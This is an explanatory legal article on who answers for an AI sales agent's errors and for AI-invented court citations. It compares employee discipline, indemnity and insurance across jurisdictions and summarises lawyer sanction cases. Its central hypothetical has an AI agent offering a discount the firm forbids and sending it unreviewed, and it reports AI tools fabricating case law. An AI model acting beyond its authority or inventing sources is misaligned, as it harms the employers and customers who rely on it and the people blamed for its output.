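The employer usually has more money than the employee and owes the customer the goods at the agreed price. Employers also normally have insurance against their employees' wrongs, according to the US textbook chapter *Agent's Personal Liability* from Saylor Academy. The customer may want to keep working with the account manager, too. If the firm has to honour the price anyway, the customer doesn't need to find out whether the manager, the boss or the software was at fault.

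An outsider may prefer to sue a company even when individuals told its agent what to do. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, which Perplexity appealed.

Changes in insurance could make people who are harmed more likely to sue employees personally. SBAM reports that several US insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley, have filed policy exclusions for risks from generative and autonomous AI. An employer without cover is still liable, but it may be unable to pay a large claim. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an English case that did not involve AI, the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a negligent valuation, after the surveyor's employer had gone bankrupt and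 lost its insurance cover.

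## Can the employer discipline the employee or recover the loss?

The firm can fairly discipline the account manager for something they did wrong, such as ignoring a workable rule about checking. Dismissing the manager over an email they never saw would be hard to defend in England but usually legal in the US. Recovering the $8,000 is harder than disciplining the manager, and the rules differ widely between California, England and Germany.

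### A lawyer's test for discipline

In Canadian HR Reporter, Lapointe focuses more on the employee's conduct than on the severity of the AI's error. The employer should already have trained staff to follow a policy on approved tools, what information they can enter and human review. Lapointe distinguishes employees who followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked the output but still made a mistake from those who skipped these steps, for whom discipline is appropriate. The employer still has to investigate and hear the employee's side, as in any other disciplinary case. Lapointe advises against rigid rules under which a specific mistake automatically leads to suspension or dismissal.

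The account manager knew that the firm forbids the discount, but the AI agent offered it and sent the email automatically, so the manager couldn't review it first. Discipline should therefore depend on what the manager did afterwards. The manager deserves at least a warning if they noticed three similar offers in the sent folder last week and kept quiet, but probably doesn't if they had six hours of messages to read and no time set aside for it.

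### Fair dismissal in England

Under Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer must show its reason for a dismissal, which can be the employee's conduct or capability. An employment tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient, taking into account the employer's size and administrative resources. In misconduct cases, tribunals have long followed *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978). They ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably. Because they don't ask what they would have done themselves, they can uphold a dismissal they consider harsh.

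In a case about an AI agent, an employer would probably go wrong in the investigation. Acas' *Step 1*, guidance from the public body that advises on workplace disputes, warns that disciplinary decisions are likely to be unfair without a reasonable investigation. The manager's name on the discount email shows almost nothing about the manager's conduct. The investigator would need to find out who switched on automatic sending, whether the manager could have switched it off, and whether anybody gave the agent the discount rules.

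A tribunal claim could also give the manager access to evidence that only the firm holds. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says tribunals define "document" so broadly that the term probably includes prompts and AI output. It was writing about employers who use AI to help decide disciplinary cases, but the same reasoning should apply to the sales agent's instructions and activity logs if they are relevant to the dispute.

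The firm would also have to decide whether it was accusing the manager of misconduct or poor performance. The Acas code of practice covers both, though employers with a separate capability procedure may use that for performance. Someone who approves a bad email because they are tired by the sixtieth prompt has arguably performed badly. The usual response is a warning and time to improve, which won't help much if there are still 120 prompts the next day. Under Dutch law, an employer can't dismiss someone for being unsuited to the job if the cause is insufficient training or poor working conditions, according to Law & More's *Summary dismissal for underperformance*.

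Dismissal without notice requires much more. In *Mr A Kianfar v Proterms Limited*, an employment tribunal summarised the test as conduct that undermines trust and confidence so badly that the employer should no longer have to keep the employee. Typical examples are dishonesty, intentional disobedience and serious negligence. Secretly connecting a private agent to the work mailbox after the firm had banned this might meet the test, but a single unauthorised discount that the manager never saw almost certainly wouldn't.

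Many employees in Britain can't yet bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim because they need two years' service. The requirement falls to six months on 1 January 2027, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. An account manager with one year's service has no ordinary claim if the job ends this month, but would have one if it ended in January. The cap on compensation for lost earnings ends on the same day. Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed* gives the current cap as £123,543 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower. The government says the vast majority of awards are well below the cap, so the shorter qualifying period will probably matter more to a typical account manager.

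### Employment at will in the US

Most US employees work *at will*, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time, without notice, for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. The employer doesn't need a policy or an investigation, and can dismiss someone based on a factual mistake. Montana is the only state where employers generally need good cause after a probationary period. Union agreements usually require just cause, as do some individual contracts. An account manager without such protection could lose the job over the discount even if the boss had chosen all of the agent's settings.

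The law does prohibit some reasons for discipline, such as discrimination and certain kinds of retaliation. If the firm dismissed an older manager over an agent's error but only warned a younger one for the same error, the difference could be evidence of age discrimination. The law also protects some workers who report a faulty system. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes a worker whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs approved the worker's blog post about it, then let the worker go, and has failed to block the resulting whistleblower claim. But that case involves a government agency, and an account manager at a private firm who complains about the sales agent's mistakes may have no equivalent right.

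Fault matters more when a dismissed employee applies for unemployment benefits. Many states deny benefits to employees dismissed for misconduct but don't count ordinary carelessness as misconduct. The account manager could therefore lose the job lawfully and still receive benefits.

### Few rulings so far

Rulings on employees dismissed because an AI system got a fact wrong are very hard to find. Employment disputes often settle privately, and at-will employees have few grounds to sue. A dismissal can also take a year or more to produce a published decision, and agents that act for office workers are new.

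The closest recent ruling concerns the tone of emails an employee drafted with AI. ACS's *Software developer loses case after using AI* describes a developer who had worked for Fujifilm Data Management Solutions for more than a decade. After a colleague criticised their work in May 2025, the developer used generative AI to draft emails to managers, and a simple bullying complaint grew into allegations of sex discrimination, sexual harassment and breaches of workplace law. The company dismissed the developer that August, and Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal. It found that AI had contributed to "combative and demanding" emails and had given the developer "a false sense of security" about them.

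The developer had reviewed and edited the drafts and accepted responsibility for them, so this fits Lapointe's approach easily. The case would support disciplining an account manager who read the discount email and sent it anyway, but it offers little guidance on an email nobody read. A panel of the Commission later refused permission to appeal, and FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* reports that the panel saw no broader implications in the case.

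Disputes over ordinary mistakes are more useful for now. Personalwissen's *Arbeitsrecht kompakt* (2026) summarises a Munich case in which an airline dismissed a worker without notice for giving passengers unauthorised upgrades. The airline argued that the worker had knowingly broken internal rules to benefit acquaintances. The worker replied that they had acted in good faith to keep customers happy and had cleared the upgrades with colleagues. The labour court overturned the dismissal because, even if the worker had broken the rules, the airline should have given a warning first. An upgrade is a lot like a discount, but the account manager, unlike the airline worker, didn't choose to give one.

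In Ireland, a technician adjusted the pressure on a clamp, and the company had to scrap medical monitors. The Irish Times' *Technician blamed when insulin monitors had to be scrapped wins €8,000* (2026) reports that the technician won compensation because the company's disciplinary process was unfair. The technician may still have been at fault, but an expensive error doesn't excuse a hasty investigation.

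The closest case to leaving an AI agent running unattended comes from a Canadian steel mill. Chivers Law's *Employee Reinstated* (2026) reports that an operator restarted the line after a stoppage and went to the bathroom. A steel billet had cooled during the stoppage, and when it entered the mill it caused extensive damage and halted production. The employer dismissed the operator, but the operator's union won reinstatement on the ground that a lapse of judgment didn't warrant dismissal. The operator was protected by a union agreement, which most office workers in Canada and the US don't have.

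### Is an agent an ordinary work tool?

Lapointe's claim that AI is "an ordinary work tool" fits many cases, such as when an employee pastes in an AI's text unread. The comparison also protects employees, because an employer that gives someone an unfamiliar machine without training can't fairly blame them for every accident. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* adds a practical argument for the word "tool", which is that people expect to supervise a tool but tend to assume that a personified agent is capable and well informed.

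The comparison with the steel mill is still useful when an agent acts without being asked. The mill also kept running while its operator was away, but the operator had restarted the line and chosen when to leave, and leaving a dangerous machine unattended can be careless. If the account manager switched on automatic sending and never opened the sent folder, the firm can criticise those choices in the same way. If the boss switched it on, the manager hasn't misused anything, and the firm would be disciplining the manager for the agent's choice of words.

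A mill also does roughly the same thing every time, so an employer can train people on its known dangers. The sales agent decides what to offer, and the boss and the manager may not have foreseen a discount. In that respect, the manager is more like a supervisor with an unreliable junior. Supervisors can fairly be disciplined for failing to supervise, but they normally have the authority to correct the junior, restrict the junior's duties or ask for a replacement. An employee who can't change the agent's settings has the same responsibility without that authority.

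The comparison with an ordinary tool is weakest when the employer requires staff to use the agent. An employee who refuses may be disobeying an instruction, and one who checks every message will miss their target. A delivery driver can still be at fault in a van the company chose. But if the company also fitted a device that sometimes steered the van by itself, and set a schedule that left no time to watch it, most people would ask about the company's decisions before the driver's. An employer that treats the agent as an ordinary tool should accept the usual duties of supplying one, which are to choose a suitable tool, train people to use it and fix it when it goes wrong.

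### Is the $8,000 really a loss?

To recover anything, the firm has to prove that the manager's conduct cost it money. It collected $72,000 instead of $80,000, but the customer might not have bought at the full price. If the customer would otherwise have gone to a rival, the discount may have earned the firm a profit. The loss is much easier to prove if the customer had already agreed to pay $80,000.

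The firm also needs to show that the manager was at fault. Employees don't generally guarantee good results to their employer, and the manager's name on the email doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

### California

California puts most of the cost of ordinary mistakes on the employer. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to cover employees' necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs or from following instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. Employees can't waive this right. If the customer sued the account manager over the agent's email, the firm would normally have to pay the manager's reasonable legal costs. If the manager had followed the boss's instruction to refund a customer from the manager's own money, the firm would have to repay the manager.

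The firm can't simply take $8,000 out of the manager's pay. Section 221 prohibits employers from taking back wages they have paid, and the state's wage orders bar deductions for cash shortages, breakages and lost equipment unless the employee was dishonest, acted wilfully or was grossly negligent. The reasoning is that some losses from simple carelessness are a normal cost of business. The firm may still be able to calculate commission on the $72,000 it received, if the commission plan works that way.

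In California, an employer can sue an employee under section 2865, which makes employees liable to their employer for damage caused by a "culpable degree of negligence". That phrase seems to mean something worse than an ordinary mistake, and it would be difficult to apply to a manager who never saw the email. The manager would still have to pay for a defence. In *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011), a California appeals court held that section 2802 doesn't require an employer to pay an employee's legal fees when the employer itself sued the employee and lost.

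Many other US states have no general indemnity law like California's, so a manager there may have to rely on their contract or a company indemnity policy. Federal law mainly stops employers from deducting their losses from an employee's pay when this would cut into the minimum wage or overtime pay, and it restricts such deductions for many salaried staff.

### England

English law gives the employer a stronger claim in principle. In January 1949, a lorry driver named Lister reversed in a yard and knocked down his father, who worked for the same company, Romford Ice. The father won £1,600 from the company. Its insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking for its consent. A majority of the House of Lords upheld the order against the son, who had to repay the damages and more than £400 in costs, as Commercial Motor's *Lords Reject Lorry Driver's Appeal* (1956) reported.

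*Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd* held that a skilled employee generally owes the employer a contractual duty to take reasonable care. The employee, a driver, argued that his contract also contained an unwritten promise that the employer or its insurance would protect him. The majority refused to imply such a term and disregarded the employer's insurance when deciding what the two sides owed each other.

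The decision remains good law, according to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, updated in March 2026. British insurers agreed in 1959 not to use it against employees who injured a fellow employee, unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, but that agreement doesn't cover an unauthorised discount. Employers still have reasons not to sue. Few employees can pay a large judgment, colleagues would notice the lawsuit, and suing over $8,000 could easily cost more than it recovers.

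Employers occasionally win such claims for purely financial losses. In *Janata Bank v Ahmed* (1981), the Court of Appeal held a bank manager liable to the bank for careless lending. If the account manager had approved the discount without reading it, the firm could make a similar argument. But it generally couldn't deduct the money from the account manager's wages unless the contract allowed it or the account manager had agreed in writing beforehand.

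Other decisions limit the reach of *Lister*. In an earlier case, *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a hospital board sought reimbursement from an inexperienced doctor after a patient died under anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal made the doctor pay only 20% because the board had failed to supervise properly. The same split would leave the account manager owing $1,600. In a 1973 case, a contractor that had promised to cover certain losses of the carmaker Ford tried to recover the money from Ford's careless employee. The Court of Appeal refused by a majority. An AI supplier that had agreed to cover the firm's losses might face the same obstacle if it tried to recover them from the manager.

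### Germany

German labour courts divide losses between employer and employee according to how careless the employee was. The rule comes from decades of case law, and since 1994 the Federal Labour Court has applied it to all work done for the employer's business, not just dangerous work. The employee pays nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence, though courts can reduce the amount in cases of gross negligence if it is far out of proportion to the employee's wages. An employee who intended the harm pays in full. The employer has to prove the employee's fault.

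When courts divide a loss, they consider the employee's pay and position, the risk involved in the work and whether the employer could have insured against it. In a case the Federal Labour Court decided in 2010, a cleaner pressed the wrong button on a medical scanner while trying to silence an alarm, causing tens of thousands of euros in damage. The cleaner had been grossly negligent but earned only €320 a month, and had to pay a year's wages, €3,840.

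The same division applies when an outsider sues the employee. If a rival company sued the account manager for something defamatory in the agent's email, the employer would have to cover the same share of the damages as it would have borne if the loss had been its own. This protects the manager only if the employer can pay.

The table shows estimates of what the account manager might owe in each place, assuming that the customer would have paid the full $80,000 and that no contract term changes the result.

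| What the manager did | California | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the email, and the boss had chosen automatic sending | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Approved the email unread, late in a queue of 120 | Probably nothing | Up to $8,000, probably less if the firm was also at fault | Nothing, or a share such as $4,000 |
| Switched on automatic sending against a clear rule | Possibly $8,000, through a lawsuit | Up to $8,000 | Most or all of it |

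The last row isn't certain even in Germany. If an employee breaks a rule on purpose, German courts treat the resulting damage as deliberate only if the employee also intended the damage.

### Who is insured?

Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't pay the $8,000, because it covers claims other people make against the firm, and here the firm has received less for its goods than it wanted. Insurance becomes important if the agent defames a rival or sends out a client's file.

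A standard US general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, including defamation. It normally insures the company, and also its employees for what they do in their jobs. *Professional indemnity* insurance, usually called errors and omissions cover in the US, pays for claims over careless professional work. Many of these policies cover employees too, but the wording varies. US insurers generally can't recover a payment from someone they insure, so an account manager covered by the firm's policy is unlikely to face a claim like the one against Lister.

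New exclusions could remove this protection. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. SBAM reports that by the summer the office was also considering exclusions for agentic AI. Insurers decide which exclusions to adopt, and some have written their own, so two firms using the same AI sales agent may have very different cover.

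An exclusion normally depends on what caused the claim, so it can remove cover from both the employer and the employee. Suppose a rival sues the firm and the account manager for $200,000 because the agent falsely told customers that the rival was under investigation for fraud. If the policy covered the claim, the insurer would normally pay to defend both. If a broad AI exclusion applied, the firm would have to pay its own lawyers, and the manager would depend on the firm for a defence. In California the firm would probably owe the manager a defence, but in a state without a similar law it might not. The firm might even argue in its own defence that the manager had ignored instructions.

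Good records would help with any such claim. In a *Wall Street Journal* piece quoted by SBAM, Haran Segram argues that if an organisation can't reconstruct what its agent did, it can't defend itself, "and neither can its insurer".

The risk continues after an employee changes jobs. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. If the firm closes, or renews with an AI exclusion, a former account manager could lose cover for an email the agent sent two years before.

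## What changes when the signature carries a professional duty?

An account manager's name at the end of an email identifies the sender but doesn't certify the contents. A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies it and is personally responsible for every case it cites, even if an AI agent drafted it. Doctors, auditors and engineers also sign work under professional duties, but most published decisions about AI concern lawyers, probably because opponents check what lawyers file and judges explain their penalties in writing.

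### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to the pleadings, motions and other papers that lawyers present to federal courts, and many state courts have a similar rule. By presenting a paper, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

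Citing an invented case breaks the rule even if the lawyer didn't mean to deceive anyone, because an invented case isn't existing law. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, the judge asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. The duty to inquire is also *non-delegable*. A lawyer can ask someone else to check the citations, but still answers to the court if that person gets them wrong. An Oregon appeals court, quoted by Law & Crime, similarly said that the lawyer who signs the final brief certifies that its citations are accurate and "not contrived from thin air", whether the first draft came from a partner, an associate or a computer.

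The duty has limits. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 California case listed in Charlotin's database of AI errors in court, a declaration cited a criminal case that didn't exist. The judge refused to punish anyone because the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, an established legal research service, and was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

Courts also disagree about how much fault a penalty requires. A party seeking sanctions must normally give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, but a judge who raises the problem unprompted doesn't have to. For this reason, the federal appeals court in New York requires bad faith in such cases and the one in San Francisco ordinarily reserves penalties for conduct close to contempt of court, though the Kansas judge required neither.

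In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed penalties only against the individual who had signed, not their law firm, because the rule was meant to make that person feel responsible. Since a 1993 amendment, a court that punishes a violation by a partner, associate or employee must also hold the firm jointly responsible, unless there are exceptional circumstances.

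Lawyers may still use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from a company that sells legal data, notes that under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must carefully review anything they give to a court, and managers must set clear policies. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that might learn from it and reveal it. State bars have added their own advice. In February 2025, a Texas ethics committee told lawyers always to verify what an AI system produces and not to bill clients for the hours it saved them.

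Opinion 512 lets lawyers bill for the time they spend reviewing AI output, so checking is a recognised part of their paid work. The account manager's six hours of checking are unpaid and come on top of all their other work.

### Leiske v. Kidd

A Delaware case shows how an AI error can get past several people at a well-prepared firm. *Leiske v. Kidd* concerned the advance payment of legal fees and was heard in the Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer was a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger and chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and shorten arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. The lawyer then filed the brief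 on 22 January 2026 without reading the cited cases or rechecking the citations.

Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained quotations and legal principles that AI had made up. In a letter the next day, the lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review. The lawyer included a corrected brief, but had only removed the quotation marks from the false statements and left the statements in. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who run companies almost always have a financial stake in them, though that decision was about someone who used company money for personal benefit.

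The defendants complained again. On 29 January the lawyer insisted that the cases were real and supported the arguments. The lawyer also said the defendants should have discussed the errors privately first, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". The plaintiffs won the fee dispute a few days later, but the judge kept the AI question open.

On 1 July, the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) ordered the lawyer and the firm to *show cause*, that is, explain why they should not be punished. Will wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The objection about private discussion also failed, because the two sides had nothing to negotiate once a lawyer had given false citations to a court.

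Will required sworn answers from both the lawyer and the firm. The lawyer had to say who typed the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether the lawyer had personally read the cases before filing the correction. The firm had to describe its AI policies and how it had told staff about them, and to identify any exceptional circumstances. An employer investigating the discount could usefully ask the same questions.

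The firm and the lawyer apologised in July and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. On 13 November Will ordered the lawyer to pay the court $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm. Under a policy Richards Layton adopted in July 2025, an experienced lawyer had to check anything AI produced for errors and omissions. By the time the brief went in, over 200 people at the firm had also taken its course on AI ethics. Brinsa reports that Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. Will also saw no point in sending the lawyer on an ethics course, because the lawyer had already taken several and led training at the firm.

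### Why the training protected the firm and not the signer

The outcome seems fair to this signer, who picked the tool, decided who would check the citations and had the authority to delay or rewrite the brief. Nobody at the firm had set a target of 120 briefs a day. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone applies to people with little control, so it doesn't describe a partner who chairs the AI subcommittee well.

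It would be a worrying model for other employers. The training didn't prevent the error, and the person who made it was one of the trainers. If a policy and a course are enough to clear an employer, the easiest way for a firm to protect itself is to write a rule telling staff to check everything, whether or not they have time. The account manager's firm could write that rule in an afternoon and use it as a defense in court, even though the manager would break it every day.

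But courts don't always accept a policy as enough. In the Kansas case, one law firm had banned AI for drafting court documents, and two of its senior lawyers argued that they therefore had no reason to suspect anything. The judge said that a ban with no training, enforcement or checking procedure wouldn't stop the same thing from happening again, particularly when outside lawyers who aren't bound by the ban write part of a brief. The judge ordered the firm's managing partner to introduce specific procedures and file a description of them.

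Firms have often escaped formal sanctions after one lawyer accepted the blame. In November 2025 a federal judge in Oregon spared the firm Buchalter, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. The firm had promised to educate its lawyers about misuse of AI. Another firm, Gordon Rees, also avoided a sanction. It voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over invented cases, and a bankruptcy judge in Alabama then found that it had taken "reasonable steps", ABA Journal reported. The judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible, who is no longer with the firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*.

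Other courts have sanctioned the firm along with the lawyer, or only the firm. Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* that a New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and the lawyer's firm together. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 between them and didn't sanction any individual lawyer.

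A non-delegable duty also protects junior staff. The July order in *Leiske* required explanations from the signer and the firm, but not from the junior lawyer or the paralegal who had checked the citations. The signer tried to pass some of the blame to the paralegal, but the rule prevented it. In an ordinary office, the person whose name is on the output is often the most junior person involved, so holding that person responsible often puts the blame on junior staff.

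### Signing without reading

Lawyers who sign late, or lend their names to work they have never seen, are more like the account manager. Many are *local counsel*. A lawyer who doesn't belong to a court's bar can usually appear there for a single case, but needs a member, the local counsel, to vouch for them and take part.

In the Kansas case, five lawyers signed two briefs filed in July 2025. One of them had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and in one prompt had told it to act as a judge and write an order in the client's favour. The worse of the two briefs contained eleven false or misdescribed authorities. The judge found that all five had broken Rule 11 and admonished them publicly, but set the other penalties according to each person's fault.

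| Signer | Part in the briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main author, from a separate firm | Used ChatGPT, didn't verify the results and didn't tell the others | $5,000, removal from the case and an order to report to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer and managing partner | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to introduce checking procedures |
| Senior lawyer | Read neither brief and was abroad on holiday when they went in | $3,000 |
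| Local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Drafted other passages and made small edits to the faulty brief | None |

The main author was caring for two dying relatives at the time. The judge was sympathetic but pointed out that the author could have asked the court for more time or a colleague for help. The two lawyers who read nothing, the judge said, "did not have to sign the documents". By contrast, an account manager whose mailbox is used by software to send messages can't withhold a signature from one message or ask a judge to postpone the rest.

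The junior associate's treatment is more encouraging for employees. Senior lawyers had not asked or expected the associate to check the cases, and the author had thirty years' experience. The judge wrote that superiors had put the associate in "an untenable position", and expected the firm's new procedures to stop it from happening again. The associate was still at fault for breaking the rule, but lack of authority reduced the penalty.

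*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family dispute over a winery, led to much larger penalties. In early 2025 the plaintiffs filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The court thought the client had probably used AI to draft them, and the lead lawyer has denied ever using it. If both are right, the lawyer was responsible for text the client had generated with AI. When the defendants served a sanctions motion, the plaintiffs filed amended briefs that deleted the false citations but kept the legal claims they had supported. The judge called this an attempted coverup and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

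The judge priced the lead lawyer's fine using a scale from the state's appeals court, at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

If the penalty were fixed, a lawyer might decide that outsourcing research to a chatbot was worth the risk. The judge therefore added $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees, for a total of $110,204.38. In October 2026, Vaquill found no larger US penalty in Charlotin's database. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State bar, also treats the case as an extreme example. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

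An Oregon lawyer acting as local counsel had to pay 15% of the fees, or $14,205.66, despite signing none of the three briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. Local counsel had signed the application that let the lead lawyer appear, which included a promise to "meaningfully participate". The judge had already warned both lawyers about breaking local rules and asked local counsel to help. Local counsel also had "serious concerns" about the client and the lead lawyer, but decided to withdraw only after the briefs were filed and didn't review any of them beforehand.

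The judge added that local counsel doesn't ordinarily have to confirm that the other lawyer's citations are real. So the fault in Oregon was taking no part in the case after a warning, while in Kansas, where local counsel did sign the briefs, it was failing to check them. Like the Oregon lawyer, an employee whom sales software has selected as the "fallback sender" lends a name to someone else's messages, but the employee hasn't promised to take part and may not have been warned.

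In November 2026 a federal judge in Delaware was more lenient. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules because a brief from the previous year cited invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

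Late receipt alone can't explain this difference, because local counsel in Kansas also got the briefs on the day they were due, accepted the duty to check them and still paid $1,000. The judges may have weighed similar conduct differently. *Louisiana Atty Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Filing* (Perez, 2026) reports that a Louisiana judge fined one lawyer $1,000 and spared three co-counsel. FindLaw describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides had signed filings with invented cases. The Blaze quotes the judge's warning about "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel" and reports fines of $1,000 to $3,500.

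### Does admitting the error help?

Several judges have written that the penalty depended partly on how the lawyer responded after someone found the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026. The court said it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more open.

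In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, the federal appeals court in San Francisco imposed far harsher discipline on a lawyer, including a six-month suspension from practice before that court. The judges attributed the severity to the lawyer's repeated lack of candour. They advised that "there is no upside to denying the use of generative AI" or presenting an invented case as a typing error. A lawyer who replaces a false citation with a real one must also disclose that AI invented the first.

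Lawyers who tried to shift the blame for errors have fared badly. In Colorado, a lawyer told a judge that a legal intern was responsible for false citations, then admitted six days later to using ChatGPT. The state's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed on condition of two years' probation. A US government lawyer told a court that errors came from a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that the lawyer had knowingly and intentionally violated the duty of candour, and referred the case for possible discipline.

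By contrast, Choe-Groves (2026), a judge hearing a case in Delaware's federal court, declined in August to punish a lawyer who had explained how the AI errors happened and shown that they understood how serious the errors were. The judge warned the lawyer that further mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

These rulings don't show how much candour reduces a penalty. Lawyers who made one small mistake may find it easier to confess than those who filed 15 invented cases, so some of the leniency could be due to the size of the mistake. An apology also doesn't guarantee a light penalty. The main drafter of the Kansas briefs admitted using ChatGPT without checking the results, expressed remorse and asked the judge not to punish the others, but still received the heaviest penalty. The drafter had also claimed that about 95% of the faulty brief was human work. The judge compared the drafts,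 rejected that claim and cited it as one reason for further sanctions.

The advice is still sound, and the practitioner blog Delaware Litigation drew similar lessons from the July order in *Leiske*. Judges set penalties for lawyers partly to deter repetition, and a lawyer who hides an error gives the judge reason to expect another. An account manager's boss may well reason the same way, though no rule requires the boss to reward honesty.

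### How common are these cases?

Charlotin's database held 509 cases in early November 2025, according to a *New York Times* count that the Kansas judge cited. It had 912 by late January 2026 and 2,184 in October. In both periods it grew at a fairly steady pace of 30 to 40 cases a week.

Many of the entries concern people representing themselves in court rather than lawyers, including 28 of 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January 2026. Only three of the 50 listed the amount of a fine, and the most common outcome was a warning. The six-figure penalty in *Couvrette* is therefore not typical.

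Charlotin's count covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It isn't an error rate. The database leaves out errors nobody noticed, errors a lawyer corrected before a judge mentioned them, and false citations that had nothing to do with AI. New entries also depend on people finding and reporting decisions, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented content.

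To calculate an error rate, you would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI and how many of those contained errors, including errors nobody caught. Stanford researchers have looked for AI-assisted text in 127,518 complaints filed in four county courts in California and Oklahoma between 2020 and 2026. Such work may help estimate how many filings involve AI, but recognising AI's writing style doesn't show whether a filing states the law correctly.

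### Doctors, engineers and auditors

A doctor who signs a clinical note or a scan report adopts it as their own professional record or judgment. State medical boards discipline doctors in the US, and in the UK the General Medical Council investigates them and can bring cases before a tribunal. In its 2025 guidance on AI tools that turn consultations into notes, NHS England expects clinicians to review the output and warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims. A doctor has an advantage in checking such a note because they were at the consultation, whereas the account manager took no part in the exchange the agent is writing about.

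Licensed engineers in the US put a seal on plans to certify that they prepared them or were in *responsible charge*, meaning they had real control over the work. State licensing boards enforce this. The best-known example is the 1981 collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, and the engineers' firm approved the drawings without checking the new connection. One engineer argued that, by custom, the fabricator was responsible for designing it. A Missouri appeals court rejected this argument in 1988 and upheld the loss of two engineers' licences and the firm's certificate.

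The National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the same idea to AI. In Case 24-02, its ethics board considered an engineer who used AI software to draft plans and gave them only a high-level review. The board did not object to the software itself, but found that the engineer had failed to stay in responsible charge. The board gives ethical opinions and can't take away a licence.

An audit opinion gives *reasonable assurance* that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, and auditors normally reach it by testing samples instead of every transaction. Auditing standards set out how to choose and document those tests. Sampling is a more realistic model for 120 emails a day than a lawyer's duty to check every citation, although a sample could easily miss the one email with the discount.

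In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors and can fine or ban them, published guidance on AI in audits, including how to document the tools. Its review of the six largest firms, released at the same time, found that they weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality.

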